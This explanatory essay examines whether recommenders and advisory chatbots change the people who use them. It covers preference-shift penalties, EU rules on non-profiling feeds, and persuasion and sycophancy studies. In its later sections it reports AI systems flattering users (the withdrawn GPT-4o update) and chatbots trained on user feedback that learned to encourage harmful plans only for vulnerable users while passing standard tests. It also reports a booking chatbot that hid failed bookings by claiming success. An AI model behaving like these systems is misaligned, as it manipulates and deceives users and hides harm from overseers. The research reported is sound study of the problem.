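The penalized long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by users' initial and natural preferences, as expected, since the researchers trained it on those scores. Its large lead over the penalized myopic recommender is more interesting. Planning ahead made the preference shift worse when the objective was engagement alone, but helped prevent it when the objective included a penalty.

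The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the ordinary myopic recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", but a company that counts a 0.85% rise in watch time as an improvement, as YouTube's engineers did, would probably consider it a large drop.

In these runs, the researchers used the simulated users' true rules of change, but a real company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues used those estimates, the penalty still worked, and the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the estimates made the unpenalized recommender look much safer than it was. Its estimated score by natural preferences was +1.48, while its true score was −1.83. A company could therefore use the method to compare two recommenders, but it might wrongly approve a harmful one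 if it evaluated that one alone.

Carroll and colleagues designed an environment in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. Their results show that a penalty can work when a recommender would otherwise change people's preferences, but they don't measure how large the problem is on a real platform. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and learning how those beliefs change might take far more data of more varied kinds.

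### Removing the reward for changing people

Designers who use a penalty must decide how heavily to penalize each kind of shift. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to avoid that decision. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to specify. Their main example is a user's preferences. They propose training a system so that it gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

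They illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route.

Farquhar and colleagues instead score each plan as if the person were still on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, even if the robot pushes the person, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short way. It still responds to where the person is, but it has no reason to move them.

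A path-specific objective for a recommender works similarly. A recommendation can affect reward by changing the user's interests, and so their later responses. The objective leaves out this effect by scoring each recommendation on how many clicks it would get if the user's interests had developed in some default way.

If the default is that tastes stay the same, a long-horizon recommender would choose the neutral content in the earlier two-step example, because the extra clicks from shifting the user's taste no longer count.

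Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built:

- preferences stay as they are
- users grow slightly fonder of their favourite topic at each step
- preferences change as they would under a random recommender

All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random default did slightly better. None noticeably reduced accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The researchers didn't try to limit how the recommender affected users' loyalty to the site, because they thought it was fine to win visitors by giving them a good service.

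### Why the effect remains

Preferences on the simulated site still drifted when the recommender had no incentive to change them, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random. The myopic jazz recommender helps explain why. It earned nothing extra from changing the listener's taste, so a path-specific objective would leave its recommendations, and their effect on the listener, unchanged.

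Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this. Its ranked feed shifted political attitudes within seven weeks, even though the ranker, as X has described it, predicts only how people will respond to each post. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a counterexample. If the content somebody finds most interesting would also radicalize them, a recommender may show it to them without any incentive to radicalize anyone.

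Calculating the objective is difficult too. Over more than one step, designers would need to know how a user who had watched a video would respond later if watching it hadn't changed their tastes. No experiment can create such a user, so designers have to simulate one, which again requires a model of how people change. They also have to observe preferences at least partly and decide which parts of a person's mind count as delicate.

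### Whose preferences should count?

A penalty or a path-specific objective scores recommendations by preferences the user once had, or would have had. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any such standard is the right one. In their model, a person has a different reward function in each cognitive state, so the value of a recommendation to that person can change over time.

In the earlier example, Bob values the first conspiracy theory he is shown at −100 and, once he is a believer, each later one at +100. If showing him nothing counts as 0, the running total is −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and +100 after three. A recommender that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

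This is an instance of a general result proved by Carroll and colleagues. If a change in a person can't be reversed and leads to a higher average reward per step than the recommender could ever get without it, a recommender of this kind will always have an incentive to cause the change if its horizon is long enough. For example, if the change lowers reward by a total of C at the start and raises it by g per step afterwards, the gain outweighs the initial loss after more than C/g steps.

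A short horizon doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less, and a short-horizon recommender ignores that loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

They compared eight standards for what a system should maximize when it can change the people it serves:

| Standard | Main weakness |
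|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward changing the person, as with Bob |
| The preferences they end up with | Ignores objections they had before the change |
| The preferences they started with | Can keep them from changing their mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Can't help them develop better preferences than those, and can still change them |
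| Their preferences at each moment, but only if these develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Their immediate reaction only | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Only what every possible future self would accept over doing nothing, choosing the best of these options | Often permits only doing nothing |

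It isn't safe to design a recommender around the preferences people started with. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will select content to keep him believing them. If he later changes his mind, it will select content to bring him back to those beliefs.

Judging a system by someone's initial preferences can even require it to change them. Suppose a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him after he comes to regret it. The standard based on how he would have developed without the system fails in the same way, because he would have kept the ambition if nobody had encouraged him. Carroll and colleagues place both their own 2022 method and path-specific objectives under this second standard.

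Carroll and colleagues used small invented examples, in which they knew every reward function, to show that all eight standards either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Such examples prove that a standard can fail, but not that it would fail often. A music app that follows its listeners' initial tastes may be a little dull, but it is unlikely to do them serious harm. The most cautious standards are also less restrictive when a person's possible selves mostly agree.

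Still, the examples suggest that designers would probably have to judge which changes are acceptable even with a better formula. The researchers who built the bridging rankers openly made such a judgment when they set out to make people less hostile to their political opponents.

### The right to a feed without profiling

Another approach is to let users decide whether they want a personalized recommender. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that the rule also covers recommended advertisements. Article 27(3) supports the rule by requiring the setting to be easy to find and change, and Article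 25 supports it by prohibiting designs that deceive or manipulate users.

The law doesn't specify what the alternative feed should contain. Facebook and Instagram offer posts from followed accounts in chronological order. TikTok shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. A feed of popular videos doesn't use the viewer's own data, but it still favours whatever other people respond to. The alternative feed is therefore not personalized, but it may still be designed to increase engagement.

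People who choose a feed without profiling also have to be able to keep it. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched back to the profiled feed whenever somebody reopened the app or moved to another section (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). In October an Amsterdam court ruled that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It ordered Meta to remember the choice and make the option easy to find.

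Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, though about 4% of users didn't get the new version until at least mid-March. That month the Court of Appeal Amsterdam upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta had by then dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but the court noted that the company still disagreed and planned to contest the finding in separate proceedings. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

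Other disputes are still open. The Irish regulator is investigating whether Facebook and Instagram steer people away from feeds without profiling (Carolan, 2026, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*). Meta has asked a court to halt those inquiries (The Irish Times, 2026, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls YouTube's option for a feed without profiling "counter-intuitive and difficult to access" in a complaint about the platform.

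Official audits may miss these problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes the accounting firm EY, which inspected Facebook and found its option "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court concluded the opposite about Facebook's home page and short-video section.

### How many people use it?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people choose a feed without profiling. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into how people use recommenders. Fabbri reports that one of the research questions was how often people switch to the version without profiling, so the Commission apparently didn't know either.

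Use of other optional settings suggests that the number could be small. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examined company documents released in American lawsuits over harm to children. Often fewer than 2% of minors used the safety tools that Meta and TikTok offered, such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't turn on the optional reminders. TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%, so the companies may not have wanted these tools to have much effect.

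But a tool that interrupts people is different from a feed they might prefer, and adults may behave differently from teenagers. In the experiment on X, about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began. X lets people switch feeds with tabs at the top of the screen, so more people may use the chronological one than if it were an option in a menu. The participants were also frequent users who had agreed to take part in a paid study, so the figure may not apply to everyone.

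Even people who switch may keep some of the effects of the profiled feed. On X, turning the algorithm off didn't detectably change political attitudes, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The right to switch is probably most useful to new users, who haven't yet followed accounts that a recommender suggested. But people have to choose the feed without profiling themselves, and a new user may not know it exists.

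## Does the case refute the claim that advisory AI is inert?

An advisory AI gives information or advice and leaves every further step to people. The argument from recommenders against calling such a system inert has three lines:

1. Recommenders only display information.
2. Recommenders change people.
3. So a system that only displays information isn't necessarily inert.

The claim that a system must be inert because it only displays information applies to every such system, so one clear counterexample refutes it. But a counterexample can't show that all advisory AIs change people, or that a particular one will.

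### The three claims

The evidence counts against the effect claim. X's ranked feed shifted political attitudes within seven weeks, and people who had seen poor search advertisements became less willing to click on later ones. Some of these results may not hold up, but the effect claim is false as a general rule if even one of them does.

The second premise has no bearing on the aim claim, because a hurricane forecast also changes what people do. Refuting the aim claim requires the extra premise that something chooses what a recommender shows based on its effect on the user. Engagement ranking chooses items for immediate responses such as likes, but nobody has shown that a deployed recommender chooses them for lasting changes in taste.

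Recommenders mainly count against one of the control claim's three parts, that switching a system off ends its effects. People can scroll past a post and close the app. But switching off X's ranking had no detectable effect on political attitudes, so some effects of a feed may persist after the feed is switched off.

An outcome can have more than one cause, so the inertness argument is wrong to infer from "the person decided" that "the system did nothing". Participants in the experiment on X made up their own minds, but their average opinions still depended on which feed they had been randomly assigned.

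### Are the effects too small to matter?

Most experiments on feeds found small effects or none, so someone could accept that feeds change people and still deny that they change anything important.

Whether a small effect matters depends partly on how many people it reaches. Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 50.4% to 49.6%, or 80,000 votes. If one voter in 200 switches from the leader to the rival, 50,000 votes change sides and the rival wins by 20,000. A single ranking rule can push millions of people the same way, whereas friends push each other's votes in different directions and much of their influence cancels out.

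The objection does succeed against some stronger claims. For example, the experiments don't support the view that ranking algorithms explain most political polarization. And an adviser with the same small effect on ten people would be inert for most practical purposes.

### Newspapers and books

The argument from recommenders seems to prove too much. Newspapers and novels also only display information, so the same argument would show that they aren't inert either.

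But newspapers aren't inert, and rich people have bought them to influence readers. The objection would work if the argument concluded that recommenders are unusually dangerous, because a feed would then have to differ from a newspaper. One possible difference is that an editor prints the same front page for everybody and learns little about how each reader reacted, while a recommender makes a separate selection for each person and records the response within seconds. Another is that critics can read the same front page as everyone else but can't see a stranger's feed.

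These differences make it easier for a recommender to learn what works on a particular person, but they don't show that an hour with a feed changes people more than an hour with a tabloid.

### Is the company's objective to blame?

Another reply is that feeds do harm because companies rank them for engagement, and that giving people information is harmless in itself.

The download counts in Music Lab changed what people chose, although nobody had optimized them. There is similar evidence about chatbots. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries in response to simple history questions influenced people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the answers were accurate. In the experiment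 reported in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people consulted a chatbot while deciding whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values made significantly different budget choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

Both cases involve some aims. Companies train chatbots on objectives of their own, and Wise and colleagues chose the framings. But a summary has to leave most things out, so even a writer who doesn't want to persuade has to make choices that can influence the reader.

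The objection is much stronger as a defence of the aim claim. A feed fails that claim because of what the company maximizes, and a system with a different objective might satisfy it. But anyone who gives this defence no longer relies on the fact that the system only provides information, and needs to know its objective.

### People choose to use it

Nobody forces people to open TikTok. If they keep coming back, perhaps they accept whatever it does to them.

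Users sometimes choose to have a recommender system change their preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers shouldn't try to prevent every such change, because people often consent to them. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to learn to enjoy opera. Someone who asks an app for help with this has chosen both to use the app and to change their preferences.

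People can also choose a system without choosing its effects on them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half the chatbots were sycophantic, meaning they readily told users they had acted well. After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbots rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

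Right after the chat, participants reported what they intended to do, so we don't know how many apologies the chatbot prevented. The experiment also compared two chatbots and had no group without one. But the experiment is good evidence that people can prefer the version that makes them less willing to admit fault.

Ratings from real use fit this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that conversations flagged for their potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

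Choice therefore matters to whether an influence is acceptable. It doesn't mean that there was no influence.

### Influence is not agency

Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that agents act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves, which machines can't currently do. On this view, a recommender that changes people is still a tool.

This is compatible with the argument from recommenders. Bleach isn't an agent, but it isn't inert either. Margaryan also warns that people may become dependent on AI tools in ways that reduce their autonomy, so calling something a tool doesn't imply that it leaves its users unchanged.

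Agency matters more for what we should expect from future systems. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that we can view even a question-answering AI as an agent that acts on the world through its answers, and that such an AI would be worrying if it had goals of its own. We can't learn from feeds whether a much more capable AI would have such goals.

### From a feed to a chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions is also an information-only system, as long as it can't send emails, run programs or buy things. It resembles a feed in some ways and differs in others:

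| | A ranked feed | A chatbot that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Usually nobody, since the system picks the subjects | The user asks a question |
| Repeated contact | Many items on each visit | Can stay on one subject for a whole conversation, and the user can return |
| Personalization | Based on recorded activity | Based on what the user writes, and sometimes on a memory of earlier conversations |
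| Training on the user's response | Central to engagement ranking | Depends on the company |
| Content | Selected from what other people made | Written by the system |

A person who asks a question has more control over the subject than someone who opens a feed. They can easily check an answer about when a museum closes, but they can't check advice about whether to leave their partner in the same way. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a related point by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that an AI's summary of a plan may leave out a downside that people would care about. Users are unlikely to ask about a downside they never hear of.

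A feed can only show people content that already exists, while a chatbot can write something new, such as a paragraph about a worried parent's own child. Performative power is Hardt and colleagues' measure of the most a system could change its users, so having more options can't lower it. A system that can show everything a feed can and also write new text for the same people therefore has at least as much performative power as the feed.

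Companies have also trained chatbots on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model to write answers that people will mark with a "Love" reaction, partly because these reactions correlate with long-term user retention. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate of such reactions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper warns that this signal on its own mainly captures a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

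### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a signal of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. It initially thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

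Before the release, a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users and later called this the wrong decision.

The weighted signals resemble the weighted sum that ranks a feed, though they enter at a different stage. X scores each post for each viewer just before displaying it. OpenAI used the ratings during training, which changed one model for everybody, so people who had never rated an answer got the more flattering version too. A thumbs-up is a more deliberate judgment than a click, but asking for it doesn't seem to have been enough here to avoid the problems of counting clicks.

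The episode is strong evidence that a chatbot can come to fail the aim claim without anyone intending it. It is weak evidence about effects, because OpenAI described how the model behaved but didn't measure what happened to its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users because it would be unethical to run the same kind of training to its limit on real people. They started with small language models that had already had safety training, then repeatedly let a model talk to the simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained it on the results.

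In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and liked answers that supported the plan. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When the researchers then had only 2% of users respond this way, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

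These invented ratings illustrate why training can favour such a strategy. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 0.9 on average and harmful encouragement 0.1. The other 2% rate honest advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9.

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.900 |

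Targeting the vulnerable users raises the average rating by only 0.012, so somebody looking at averages would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also didn't reveal the problem in the model trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could also produce subtler manipulation. One chatbot that helped people book tickets had learned to hide a failed booking by claiming that it had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of booking instead. (This chatbot could also use a booking tool, so it wasn't strictly an information-only system.)

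Williams and colleagues point out that companies train recommenders in much the same way, by repeatedly deploying and retraining them or by using simulated users. But the therapy chatbot wrote its own answers and was rewarded for a single reply. It earned reward by telling users what they already wanted to hear, without having to change their wishes as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did.

Another setting comes closer to user tampering. Users were undecided about a risky action, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. Their results show what a chatbot can learn in training if some people reward bad advice, but they don't measure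 how many people would reward it.

### Persuasion on instruction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 real people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

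In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

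The effect extended to money in a fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change faded. When the researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

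A feed rarely gives one subject 14 minutes of continuous attention, and it doesn't answer the reader's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI to persuade people, whereas an engagement ranker is optimized for a score. The 13.9 points therefore measure what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, and its effect when answering an ordinary question may be far smaller. Participants had also agreed to a paid study, and few people may otherwise sit through a long argument from a stranger.

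This is still stronger evidence for the effect claim than anything from feeds. The AI only displayed text, and people changed their opinions and gave away money.

### When would an adviser satisfy each claim?

An adviser satisfies the effect claim if nobody acts on its answers, if the answers concern only trivial matters, or if people would soon have learned the same things elsewhere. This makes the effect claim a poor goal for designers. Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients, B would cure the other 40%, and everyone picks A unless they have a reason not to. An adviser that can tell which patients need B would raise the cure rate from 60% to 100%, but only by changing the decisions of the 40% who would otherwise have picked A.

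The aim claim is a more realistic goal. To meet it, the company must not train the adviser on how users respond or instruct it to persuade them. The company also can't choose between finished versions by asking which one users like more, since this is an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. Repeated selection could make an adviser sycophantic even if it had never learned from a thumbs-up.

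Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design based on conditions like these in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the predictor in Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for what happens after people see its predictions. Data about those results could enter only a later round of training, as ordinary observations. They would also label most text in the training data as something a person said, rather than as fact. The system should then learn to explain why people flatter or deceive each other without learning to do it itself.

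They prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers are small, but it doesn't report measurements of either for a real system. The result covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it excludes honest mistakes and misuse.

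Even this design doesn't strictly satisfy the aim claim. A separate safety check withholds answers that seem too likely to cause harm, so it selects outputs partly for their effects. Most people would want an adviser to do this for a suicidal user. A better version of the condition might therefore allow such selection only under explicit rules that outsiders can inspect.

The control claim requires that people can reject a bad answer. Telling them that it came from an AI may not help much, because in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, labelled messages were no less persuasive than unlabelled ones. A warning about bias can work better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other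 party. But the researchers had told it to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists, so the warning made people resist advice that was probably sound. People have better control if they can check a particular answer, for example by following its sources or asking a competing adviser.

The adviser also has to respect a person's decision to stop, which can be difficult. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrides one of her requests. An adviser can avoid some of these conflicts by asking users in advance how they want to change an instruction, and by deleting its memory of them when they ask.

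Undoing the effects is the hardest condition to meet. Someone can stop using a chatbot but can't decide to forget what it told them, and even an opinion that fades within a year may have lasted through an election. An advisory AI comes closest to meeting this condition when people use it for decisions they can reverse. Before an irreversible step, such as selling a house or having an operation, they would need enough time to get a second opinion from someone who hasn't relied on the same system.
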